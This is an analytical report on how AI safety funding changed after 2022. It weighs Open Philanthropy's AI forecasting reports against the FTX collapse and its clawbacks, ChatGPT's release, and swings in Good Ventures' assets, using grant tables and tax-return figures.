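# Confounding shocks to AI safety funding after 2022: the FTX collapse, ChatGPT, donor assets and hiring

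## Who paid for AI safety work, and which forecasting reports might have moved them?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing very large-scale harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals their makers never intended. Companies and governments pay for some of it, but outside the AI companies, most of the funding has come from a few wealthy donors. Open Philanthropy has been by far the largest grantmaker.

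Between 2020 and 2023 Open Philanthropy also published a series of reports forecasting when AI able to transform the economy would arrive and how fast it would improve after that. Giving to AI safety later grew many times over, and the reports may have contributed. But in 2022 and 2023 a rival funder collapsed, ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention, the main donors lost about half their wealth and regained part of it, and grantmaking teams began to grow. Any of these could have raised or lowered budgets, so the reports' effect has to be separated from the effects of these events.

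### The funders

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in 2017. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that the organization is not a foundation and does not ultimately control the couple's money. So a forecast that persuaded a program officer could change which grants Open Philanthropy recommended to the donors, but to change the size of the budget it had to persuade Moskovitz and Tuna too.

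Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), works in about a dozen areas, including AI. Its giving across all of them rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*) and passed $1 billion in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). It manages AI risk, biosecurity and community building together, in a portfolio it used to call longtermist and now calls global catastrophic risks (GCR).

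The Future Fund made grants only between February and November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for it through the FTX Foundation. The fund supported some of the same organizations as Open Philanthropy.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019 with about $2 million. SFF is a "virtual fund" that collects applications and has a changing group of independent assessors recommend grants, which donors then pay. Under a five-year pledge that ended in 2024, Tallinn's minimum giving each year was 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. The 2024 minimum was $42 million, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reported $51 million in grants. Because the minimum depended on the price of ether and not on AI forecasts, Tallinn is a useful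 comparison for donors whose giving may have depended on AI timelines, though he was free to give more than the minimum, and did.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants for AI safety work, mostly to individuals and new projects. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, compared with about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. The fund started in 2017 within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good with money and careers. Its managers closed it in August 2026, and a new Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

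Some of these funders draw on the same money. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022. Moskovitz paid for $29 million of the $63 million recommended in SFF's main round of 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for small public grants that also tracks the larger funders. A change of mind in Moskovitz's household can therefore affect grants from Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF.

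### What they gave, year by year

Published totals for the early years are rough. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours estimated effective altruist spending on AI safety at about $40 million in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord put worldwide spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's grants across its whole GCR portfolio grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, then did not increase much in 2023. He gave no dollar figure for 2019, and AI grants may have grown at a different rate from the whole portfolio.

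The figures are better from 2022 and come from several sources. The most careful outside count for the middle years is McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), which draws on the funders' grant databases. McAleese later extended the count through 2024.

| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Future Fund | SFF | LTFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $72M (database, AI risk category) | about $32M, February to August | about $7M on AI safety (McAleese) | $5–6M, all causes |
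| 2023 | about $46M (McAleese) | closed | about $30M on AI safety; $33M in all | about $4.3M on AI safety |
| 2024 | $63.6M (McAleese); $168M (Coefficient Giving) | closed | $13.2M on AI safety (McAleese); $41M in all | about $4M on AI safety |
| 2025 | $351M (Coefficient Giving); $409M (Manifund) | closed | about $29M on AI safety; $35M in all | $1.2M, all causes |
| 2026 | over $1B expected (Coefficient Giving) | closed | $64M in all | $0.7–1.5M, all causes, before closing |

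The $72 million for 2022 is the sum of 47 grants that Open Philanthropy filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" in its public database. It is not comparable with the $46 million for 2023, because McAleese used a narrower definition of AI safety, so the table is not evidence that AI grants fell by a third. The SFF totals marked "in all" come from the fund's own chart, which Manifund reproduces. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts 89 grantees by hand and estimates the AI share for 2025 at $28 million to $31 million.

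The figures disagree most for 2024, when there are three for the same funder, and all three can be right. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reported roughly $50 million for technical AI safety research. McAleese found $63.6 million in the database. In September 2026, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reported $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together. Fieldbuilding, which includes courses, fellowships and career grants, is expensive. In 2022, the grants that Open Philanthropy filed under longtermist community growth came to about $72 million, as much as its whole AI category. Counting things like summer programs and shared offices as AI safety can therefore double the total for a year.

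A second problem is timing. A funder *commits* a grant when it promises or recommends the money, and *pays* it when the money moves, often over several later years. Most funding series record the full amount in the year of the commitment. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant of $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley covered five years. Three awards made up more than half of the 2022 total: $14.5 million for a group of alignment projects, $13.3 million to MIT for research on AI trends, and $10.7 million to the research group Redwood Research. If those three had been recorded in early 2023 instead, funding would appear to have been low in 2022 and to have risen sharply the next year.

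Counting multi-year grants in full up front also makes the 2026 total overstate current activity. Coefficient Giving described recent recommendations of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for the forecasting institute Epoch AI. Together these are recorded as about $138 million, but spread over their terms they come to about $58 million a year.

Many grants also never reach the public record, or reach it late. Berger warned that the database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors accounted for about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Manifund found that a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organization, was still missing from the database months after it was announced. Recorded amounts also change. The 2025 total for one of Coefficient Giving's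 two relevant funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in the autumn of 2026. Manifund's $409 million for 2025 is higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million, even though the database is incomplete, because Manifund adds up both funds, one of which pays for more than AI.

Incomplete grant databases can produce an apparent decline in funding. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) merged the main funders' databases, removed double counting, adjusted for inflation and scaled up the partial 2025 figures to a full year. Its first version concluded that effective altruist grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022. A reader then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of the funder's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. The decline disappeared with better figures for unpublished grants, and the revised post withdrew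 the conclusion. It added that the new figures for 2024 and 2025 were no longer comparable with earlier years.

Manifund's Trace is the broadest funding database covered here. At the time of *Announcing Trace*, it included $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003. But Manifund (2026) cautions that AI did most of the sorting by cause, and that the totals are best guesses for funders that publish nothing.

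Each source's funding totals are best compared only with its own totals for other years. By Berger's account, funding rose steeply from 2019 to 2022 and barely moved from 2022 to 2023. By Coefficient Giving's own definition, commitments doubled from 2024 to 2025 and are set to nearly triple in 2026, with $352 million in August 2026 alone. Whether funding rose after the reports therefore depends heavily on the years compared, and the largest increases came two or more years after the last report.

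The field was also becoming less dependent on one funder. Manifund's table implies that Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the money in 2025 and accounts for a little over half of what funders expect to give in 2026, followed by the OpenAI Foundation ($250 million) and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy ($200 million). These shares are approximate because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice.

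### The forecasting reports

Three Open Philanthropy researchers wrote the forecasting reports discussed here. Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. Ajeya Cotra used that kind of estimate in her "biological anchors" model. She first estimated the computation needed to train an AI system as capable as a person, using biological quantities as guides, such as the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood or the computation evolution used to produce brains. She then estimated the year in which somebody could afford that much computation, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets.

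Tom Davidson wrote the other three. In one, he deliberately ignored nearly everything known about AI progress and treated human-level AI (AGI) as a research goal that people had pursued without success since 1956. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *k*, and *m* years have passed without success, a standard rule gives the chance of success within the next *n* years as *n* / (*k* + *m* + *n* − 1). With *k* = 300, the chance for 2020 to 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. Davidson's central estimate was higher, about 8%, because he also allowed for the rapid growth of research effort and computing power.

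| Date | Report | What it estimated |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Carlsmith, brain computation | Computing power to match the brain: 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not enough |
| September 2020 (draft) | Cotra, biological anchors | Arrival of transformative AI: even odds by about 2050, roughly 15% by 2036 |
| March 2021 | Davidson, semi-informative priors | Chance of AGI judged from the field's track record: about 8% by 2036 |
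| June 2021 | Davidson, explosive growth | Whether AI could push world economic growth to 30% a year this century: plausible, far from certain |
| August 2022 | Cotra, two-year update | Even odds of transformative AI by about 2040, ten years sooner than before |
| January 2023 (draft) | Davidson, takeoff speeds | Time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it: about three years |

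The six reports are not independent evidence, because Carlsmith's work fed into Cotra's model and Davidson's takeoff report extended the same approach, in which computing power drives progress. The two that argued most plainly for urgency, Cotra's update and Davidson's takeoff draft, were also the latest.

Publication dates are a poor guide to when Open Philanthropy absorbed the forecasts. Cotra worked on biological anchors from about May 2019 to July 2020, and colleagues could read drafts well before the public did. Berger notes that Cotra later ran the organization's technical AI safety grants, so at least one forecast reached the grantmaking through its author. Other funders had no such access, so publication dates are a more reasonable starting point for them.

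### The reports and the shocks on one timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | Carlsmith's report and Cotra's draft appear |
| March and June 2021 | Davidson's reports on priors and explosive growth appear |
| February 2022 | The Future Fund opens |
| August 2022 | Cotra publishes the two-year update |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy, and the Future Fund ends |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 19 days after the FTX filing |
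| End of 2022 | Open Philanthropy, its available assets down by about half over the year, begins to review how it divides money between global health and GCR |
| January 2023 | Davidson's takeoff draft appears |
| Early 2023 | Open Philanthropy lifts a pause on new GCR commitments |
| July 2023 | Berger becomes sole chief executive after Holden Karnofsky leaves the post to work on AI risk |
| Autumn 2023 | Open Philanthropy announces a large hiring round for its GCR teams |
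| August 2026 | Coefficient Giving commits $352M to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in one month |

Annual accounts cannot separate the effects of the FTX bankruptcy and ChatGPT's release, which were 19 days apart. Even with monthly accounts this would be hard, because grants take months to investigate and a January commitment may reflect a decision from the previous summer. Cotra's update came out only about three months before the bankruptcy, which left little time to observe its effect on funding separately, and for Davidson's takeoff draft there was no such time. Only between September 2020 and February 2022 could reports have influenced funding without the Future Fund or its collapse as a confounder, and the forecasts circulating then placed advanced AI further in the future.

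### Confounder, mediator, counterfactual

Three terms from the study of cause and effect help to sort these events, and a vegetable garden can illustrate them. A gardener tries a new fertilizer in May and by September has twice the usual crop of tomatoes, but the summer was also unusually sunny. The sun is a *confounder*, an outside influence on the crop whose effect the gardener may mistake for the fertilizer's. A confounder can also hide an effect. If hail had destroyed half the blossoms, the crop might have been average, and the gardener might have thrown away a fertilizer that worked.

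In the narrower textbook sense, a confounder influences both the supposed cause and the result, as it would if the gardener had bought the fertilizer *because* the forecast promised sun. Progress in AI is a confounder in this sense. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 as Cotra was finishing the first draft, and later progress helped bring the 2022 estimate forward. The same progress could have persuaded donors directly. The FTX bankruptcy is a confounder only in the looser sense, since it didn't prompt anyone at Open Philanthropy to write a forecast, but it distorts a before-and-after comparison just as much.

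A *mediator* is a step through which a cause works. Fertilizer makes the plants grow more leaves, and the leaves feed the fruit. If a gardener compares only plants with equal numbers of leaves, the fertilizer will seem to have no effect on the fruit, because the comparison removes the difference in leaves through which it helped.

The *counterfactual* is the funding AI safety would have received if Open Philanthropy had never produced the reports, but FTX had still failed and OpenAI had still released ChatGPT. The reports' effect is the difference between actual funding and the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly.

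Hiring is hard to classify because its role depends on why it happened. If Open Philanthropy recruited grantmakers in 2023 because its own forecasts had convinced its leaders that time was short, hiring is a mediator, and some of the later grants should be attributed to the reports. If it recruited them because ChatGPT had made policymakers in Washington and London more receptive, or because the Future Fund's grantees needed a new funder, those grants should be attributed to the shocks.

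## How much money did the FTX collapse remove?

Estimates of the money lost with the Future Fund range from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly because people count different things. Some count the money the fund hoped to spend, while others count all the money it had promised, only the part promised for AI, or only the money that had reached grantees.

| | All causes | AI |
|---|---|---|
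| Hoped to spend in the first year | $100M to $1B | — |
| Committed by June 2022 | $132M | $20M |
| Committed by about 1 September 2022 | $160M | about $32M |
| Promised but never paid | about $90M | perhaps $15M to $18M |
| Paid | roughly $70M to $100M | perhaps $14M to $17M |

When the fund launched, its leaders planned to give at least $100 million and possibly as much as $1 billion within a year, as Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. No grantee had a claim to that money. The fund did not disclose an endowment, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of Reuters' reporting, so its budget depended on Bankman-Fried staying rich. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) put the loss at several hundred million dollars a year across all causes, compared with what people had expected a year before. About 15%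 of the fund's commitments by June 2022 were for AI, and at that rate a loss of $300 million a year would have cost AI work about $45 million. The AI share might have changed, since in September 2022 the fund announced its AI Worldview Prize, which offered money for arguments that would change its leaders' forecasts about AI.

Commitments are better documented. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) counted 262 grants and investments, 76 of them for AI. The September total comes from Kahn, and the $32 million for AI safety comes from McAleese, whose count stops in August. But even these lists include money that was never paid. For example, the fund's website listed $7.5 million for Our World in Data, a publisher of global statistics, whose trustees had turned down the grant after their own checks.

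Nobody published a total for what the fund paid. A person familiar with the matter put the unpaid promises at about $90 million, according to Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. Subtracting that from the $160 million in commitments leaves $70 million paid. But the fund listed part of its giving, about $31 million by June, on a separate page. If the $160 million left that part out, commitments were closer to $190 million and payments closer to $100 million. Either way, about half the promised money went unpaid. If the same share of AI grants went unpaid, AI projects lost $15 million to $18 million. The loss may have been smaller, because most AI grants were small and the fund had less reason to pay small grants in installments.

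*The New York Times* counted a much larger sum, more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organizations, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. But $500 million of that was an investment in the AI company Anthropic. FTX received shares in return, and Anthropic kept the cash. The bankruptcy managers later sold the shares to help repay FTX's customers, and McGrath (2025) reported that repayments were under way in February 2025. Without the Anthropic investment, the total is about $30 million, close to McAleese's estimate.

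That is still a lot for a small field. Based on 2022 figures for the four main funders, the Future Fund made more than a quarter of their combined AI commitments in about five months of grantmaking.

### Why so many small projects lost their funder at once

The fund's leaders wanted to learn how to give money away quickly, and two of their experiments produced nearly all of the AI grants.

In the *regranting* program, the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. These regrantors recommended grants to promising people and projects. Fund staff checked each recommendation for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours, and approved it unless they found a problem. The fund paid regrantors partly according to whether it later chose to fund the projects they had started. It set aside more than $100 million for a six-month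 trial. By mid-June regrantors had used about $31 million, and more than half of them had not yet made a grant.

The *open call*, an ordinary application round with an unusually wide invitation, opened on 28 February and ran for three weeks. It drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund supported 69, or 4%. Staff had hoped to attract founders from outside their own circles, but most of the applications they liked came from effective altruists or people already working on the fund's topics.

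| Program, to June 2022 | Grants and investments | Amount | For AI | AI amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $26M | 15 | $5M |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |

Regrantors put about 35% of their money into AI, compared with about 7% for the fund's own staff, so much of the AI giving took the form of small grants. The largest AI regrant was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on language models, and the other 59 averaged about $100,000. More than 20 regrants of $3,000 to $20,000 each, primarily for AI safety, paid for university students' summer research. Others supported a single researcher for some months, or a nine-week summer course in machine learning safety for up to 100 students.

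Many of these projects were new, and the program was designed on the assumption that somebody would fund them again. The staff judged that they would not otherwise have known about most of the opportunities that regrantors found. A student who had done well over the summer, or a project that had used its first $50,000, would normally have gone back to the Future Fund for more. After November, these grantees all needed another funder in the same few months. Open Philanthropy was the obvious choice, but it usually made larger grants and took longer to investigate them.

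### The resignation

The Future Fund's team resigned in an open letter on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, signed with three colleagues and the philosopher William MacAskill, an adviser. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had funded them. They thought there were likely "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor."

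Some grantees had planned around installments that stopped. Kahn gives an example from another of Bankman-Fried's charities, which had promised the news organization ProPublica $5 million. The charity made the first payment in February 2022 and put the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 on hold. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary, some university researchers never received promised money, and others were trying to give money back before a court could order it. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had won grants of more than $100,000 each.

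### Claims on money already paid

Even grantees who had been paid in full risked having to return money. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its remaining assets form an *estate*, which managers collect and share among the creditors. The managers can also demand the return of some payments the company made before it failed, known as clawback. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts online as Molly, explained the rules for grantees in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022).

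A *preference claim* covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX meant after about 11 August 2022. A *fraudulent conveyance claim* covers payments made up to two years before the filing, and earlier ones under some state laws. Despite the name, the recipient need not have done anything wrong. It can be enough that the company was insolvent when it paid and got nothing of similar value in return, so gifts are especially vulnerable. Grantees with a binding agreement for money they had not yet received could try to claim it as unsecured creditors, but in November 2022 it was unclear whether anything would be left for them.

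McAleese left out grants made after early August because grantees had to return many of them. This accounts for preference claims, but the Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its payments fell within the two-year period. Grantees could therefore also lose some of the $32 million that McAleese counted.

The managers pursued the largest gifts first. Molly reports in *FTX Examiner Report* that a court-appointed examiner found that FTX's companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations, and that the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. The estate's lawyers judged that pursuing the smallest donations would cost more than it would recover, but Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters.

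Outcomes varied with how much a grantee had already spent. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does technical AI safety research, still had most of its $1.25 million FTX grant, and other supporters were willing to replace the money. It decided within weeks that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and by 2024 it had returned the grant, minus its legal and administrative costs, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022). The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) returned all its FTX money.

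The largest known settlement among these groups was with Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects. Its British and American arms together paid back $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. The American arm paid about $22.5 million of this, and in its settlement the estate dropped claims to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. Most of the American arm's FTX money had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, with about $750,000 for the LTFF, according to a discussion that Oliver Habryka started on the Effective Altruism Forum. Little of the money had paid for AI safety research directly, but it had paid for the conferences, student groups and advice through which many people enter the field.

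Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs and which maintains the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, had a much harder time. It had received about $4 million from FTX and spent nearly all of it by the time of the collapse. By Habryka's account, Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000, the estate refused without a counteroffer, and Lightcone was in debt until around the third quarter of 2023. The estate sued Lightcone and its parent charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). It asked for $5 million, including a $1 million property deposit that Habryka says Lightcone never owned. In July the defense asked the court to dismiss the suit as "fatally flawed," according to Lever's *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit* (2024).

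In October 2023, the estate also asked the court for a subpoena to the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, which had received at least $6.5 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* adds that the payments ran from May to September and that the center had rejected earlier requests for information.

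Some recipients outside AI safety got better terms than Effective Ventures. GiveWell and another organization had shared a $1.5 million grant, and the estate proposed that each repay half, less costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024. Recovering the money also took a long time. White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, counted over thirty new suits over a few days in November 2024, several against political committees and nonprofits. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) reported that the estate's successor was still in court in January 2026 over $650,000 that a former employee had directed to a medical charity.

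The threat of clawbacks affected budgets even when grantees returned nothing. An organization that might have to repay a grant has good reason not to spend it, and it cannot rule out further claims until it has a written release from the FTX estate. *Process for returning FTX funds announced* warned grantees that without such a release they could face a second demand for money they had already returned.

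### Who filled the gap

Soon after the collapse, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or community building. The invitation covered grantees who had never received their money and those who wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy said it would judge these projects by the same standard as any others, while giving some weight to stability. It expected to reject a possibly sizable fraction because its funding bar was about to rise. It also decided against insuring grantees against clawbacks. Habryka says Open Philanthropy declined Lightcone's request for money to return to FTX's creditors.

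The only published total for rescue funding is the $753,162 that Open Philanthropy recommended to support the career transitions of individuals who had held Future Fund grants. That is less than 1% of the $90 million in broken promises, but it excludes organizations. Open Philanthropy listed its grants to affected organizations among its other grants, so the full size of the rescue is unknown. A grant to an AI safety group in early 2023 could have been a rescue or one that Open Philanthropy would have made anyway.

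The LTFF was the natural second choice for small projects, but its managers raised their bar too at the end of 2022 because less money was available for long-term causes. By their own ratings, the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year, according to the fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). By July 2023 the fund had about $1 million in reserve, roughly one month's spending, and had put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants that still cleared the bar.

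Not all of that strain came from FTX. Monthly applications to the LTFF about doubled while the Future Fund was still making grants, from an average of 35 in late 2021 to 69 in 2022, and then averaged 90 in early 2023. The LTFF was also trying to become less dependent on Open Philanthropy. As a transitional measure, Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

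### Replacement can look like growth

The collapse reduced the total money available to the field, but it could have raised Open Philanthropy's spending. Suppose Open Philanthropy gives $70 million a year to AI safety and the Future Fund gives $30 million. If the Future Fund closes and Open Philanthropy takes on $15 million of its grants, Open Philanthropy's total rises by 21% to $85 million, while the field's total falls by 15%. Someone who looked only at Open Philanthropy's database might credit the increase to a forecasting report, even though nobody at Open Philanthropy had changed their mind about AI.

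The comparison may also be skewed because the Future Fund probably made some grants in 2022 that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have made. Beckstead had worked at Open Philanthropy, and the fund's staff expected that other funders would have supported the best of the projects the staff chose themselves. According to a comment under the Future Fund team's resignation statement, Lightcone preferred FTX's money partly because taking it left other funders with more to spend elsewhere. If the Future Fund lowered Open Philanthropy's 2022 total, any later rise looks larger than it should.

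Adding up the funders' databases solves part of the problem but counts some work twice. If the Future Fund promised a project $200,000 in 2022 and paid nothing, and Open Philanthropy then funded the same project in 2023, the databases contain two grants for one piece of work. The same happens when a donor replaces money that a grantee has sent back to the estate. Both cases make cumulative spending look higher than it was, and the unpaid promises also make the fall after 2022 look steeper.

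It is hard to say how much of the lost funding other funders replaced. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy's spending on global catastrophic risks barely rose in 2023. That is consistent with Open Philanthropy replacing little of the money, or replacing a lot of it while its higher bar for grants reduced spending elsewhere in the portfolio. The Future Fund's pace gives a rough upper limit. Its $32 million for AI safety in about five months works out to about $75 million a year, which is probably too high because the open call was a single burst. A funder that took over every one of those projects and renewed them all at the same rate would therefore have added at most about $75 million a year. That is enough to account for most growth that Open Philanthropy could have shown in 2023 or 2024, but it is well short of the $183 million by which Coefficient Giving's AI commitments rose between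 2024 and 2025 alone.

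## How far did Good Ventures' assets swing, and did its grants follow?

Open Philanthropy's available assets, roughly the money it expects its main donors to give away over time, lost almost half their value during 2022 as the stock market fell. This left the largest funder with less money just when the Future Fund's grantees needed a new one. The loss could have hidden an effect of the forecasting reports on funding, and any rise in funding due to the later recovery could be mistaken for such an effect.

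### What the tax returns show

Good Ventures is an American private foundation, so its tax returns are public. Its financial year ends in June. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page in the news organization's database of nonprofit filings. The last column is calculated from the same filings.

| Year to June | Total assets at year end | Gifts received | Paid out for charity | Investment gain or loss |
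|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.11B | $0.55B | $106M | +$0.20B |
| 2020 | $3.34B | $1.02B | $151M | +$0.37B |
| 2021 | $4.38B | $0.27B | $168M | +$0.96B |
| 2022 | $4.00B | $0.17B | $344M | −$0.20B |
| 2023 | $5.86B | $1.91B | $338M | +$0.31B |
| 2024 | $7.94B | $0.80B | $377M | +$1.69B |

The investment column is the change in net assets, minus gifts received, plus the foundation's expenses. In the year to June 2022, for example, net assets fell by $433 million. The foundation received $170 million in gifts and had $406 million in expenses, which accounts for $235 million of the fall. The other $198 million was a loss on investments.

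That loss was only about 5% of what the foundation held at the start of the year. Yet Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, report that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about 40% between the end of 2021 and early July 2022. The periods differ, and gains in late 2021 may have offset some of the foundation's losses. But the gap probably arises mainly because Moskovitz and Tuna keep much of their wealth outside the foundation and transfer it in large lumps. The foundation's balance doesn't reflect changes in the wealth they still hold, and it jumps whenever they make a gift.

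The apparent recovery in 2023 was one of these jumps. According to Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, Moskovitz gave $1.91 billion in listed securities on 15 June 2023, two weeks before the financial year closed. Without that gift, total assets at the end of June would have been about $3.96 billion, slightly less than a year earlier. The average over the year, $4.48 billion, is a better guide to what the foundation had available than the year-end total of $5.86 billion.

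The return does not name the securities, but the foundation sold $2.01 billion of listed securities that year that had originally cost $235 million, which would fit a founder's early stock. The foundation's list of shareholdings on 30 June 2023 did not include Meta, Facebook's parent company. By then a fall in Meta's share price could still have reduced Moskovitz's personal wealth, but it would have had little direct effect on the foundation's balance.

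American tax law requires a private foundation to distribute about 5% of its average assets each year, with some adjustments, so the required amount rises and falls with its assets. This minimum did not determine how much Good Ventures gave. For the year to June 2023, Good Ventures had to distribute $197 million but gave out $338 million. It also carried forward $271 million of excess distributions, which it could count toward later years' requirements.

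### Why GiveWell lost most

When its assets shrink, Open Philanthropy has to choose which grants to give up. Berger and Favaloro describe an idealized way to choose. Staff would list every grant they could make over the next 50 years, rank the grants by how much good each dollar does, and fund them from the top until the money ran out. The last grant funded would set the *funding bar*, the lowest value for money at which they would still make a grant. With less money they would stop higher up the list, so the bar would rise.

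They measure value for money in multiples. A grant at 1,000x does 1,000 times as much good per dollar as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In their example, a charity that distributes bednets can do nearly as much good with a second $10 million as with the first, because it can expand to a place with only slightly less malaria. A charity that researches malaria treatments may not find enough qualified scientists to hire. The table applies their numbers to a bar that rises from 950x to 1,050x.

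| | First $10M | Next $10M | Funded at 950x | Funded at 1,050x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 1,100x | 1,000x | $20M | $10M |
| Malaria research | 2,000x | 500x | $10M | $10M |

The higher bar halves the bednet grant but doesn't change the research grant, even though the research charity's second $10 million would do much less good. The effect of raising the bar depends on how many possible grants lie close to it.

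Economists call this sensitivity *elasticity*. Open Philanthropy's model assumes that value for money and scale trade off at a fixed proportional rate, so that spending is proportional to *b*^(−*e*), where *b* is the bar and *e* is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 3, a bar 10% higher cuts spending by about 25%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it cuts spending by about 5%. (Both values are only illustrations.)

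Open Philanthropy gave $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2021 and tentatively planned to give $500 million for 2022. It settled on $350 million, 30% below the plan. That was a smaller percentage drop than the one in Open Philanthropy's assets, although the allocation should have fallen by a larger percentage because GiveWell recommends highly scalable charities.

This was because GiveWell was finding more good projects than expected. Open Philanthropy had forecast about $430 million of opportunities at least eight times as cost-effective as giving cash to very poor people, but GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million. With both the loss of wealth and the additional projects included, the model supported anything from $250 million to $450 million, and Open Philanthropy chose the middle of that range. The loss of wealth alone would therefore have led to a cut of more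 than 30%.

Total giving still rose by about $250 million, to more than $650 million. Open Philanthropy had hoped to double the 2021 figure of roughly $400 million, but it fell about $150 million short. It cut GiveWell's planned allocation by the same amount, which could account for the whole shortfall.

Global health probably accounts for most of the growth too. GiveWell's allocation rose by $50 million, and Open Philanthropy awarded $150 million through its Regranting Challenge, a competition that funded strong programs at other foundations. If the total includes that money, these two items make up about $200 million of the $250 million increase. A rise in Open Philanthropy's overall giving is therefore weak evidence that it gave more to AI safety.

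AI safety in 2022, like malaria research and unlike bednet distribution, was limited more by a shortage of capable researchers and organizations than by money. Open Philanthropy had usually run out of good longtermist grants before it ran out of money for them. The fall in assets should therefore have cut AI safety funding much less than global health funding, and Open Philanthropy did expand its longtermist grantmaking that year. By late 2022, however, it believed that its longtermist areas could use more money productively, so a larger AI budget would increasingly have to come at the expense of other spending.

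### Testing the link between wealth and grants

Up to late 2022, Open Philanthropy's yearly grants showed little visible correlation with Bloomberg's estimates of Moskovitz's wealth. This could mean that his wealth had little influence on the grants, but there are other explanations.

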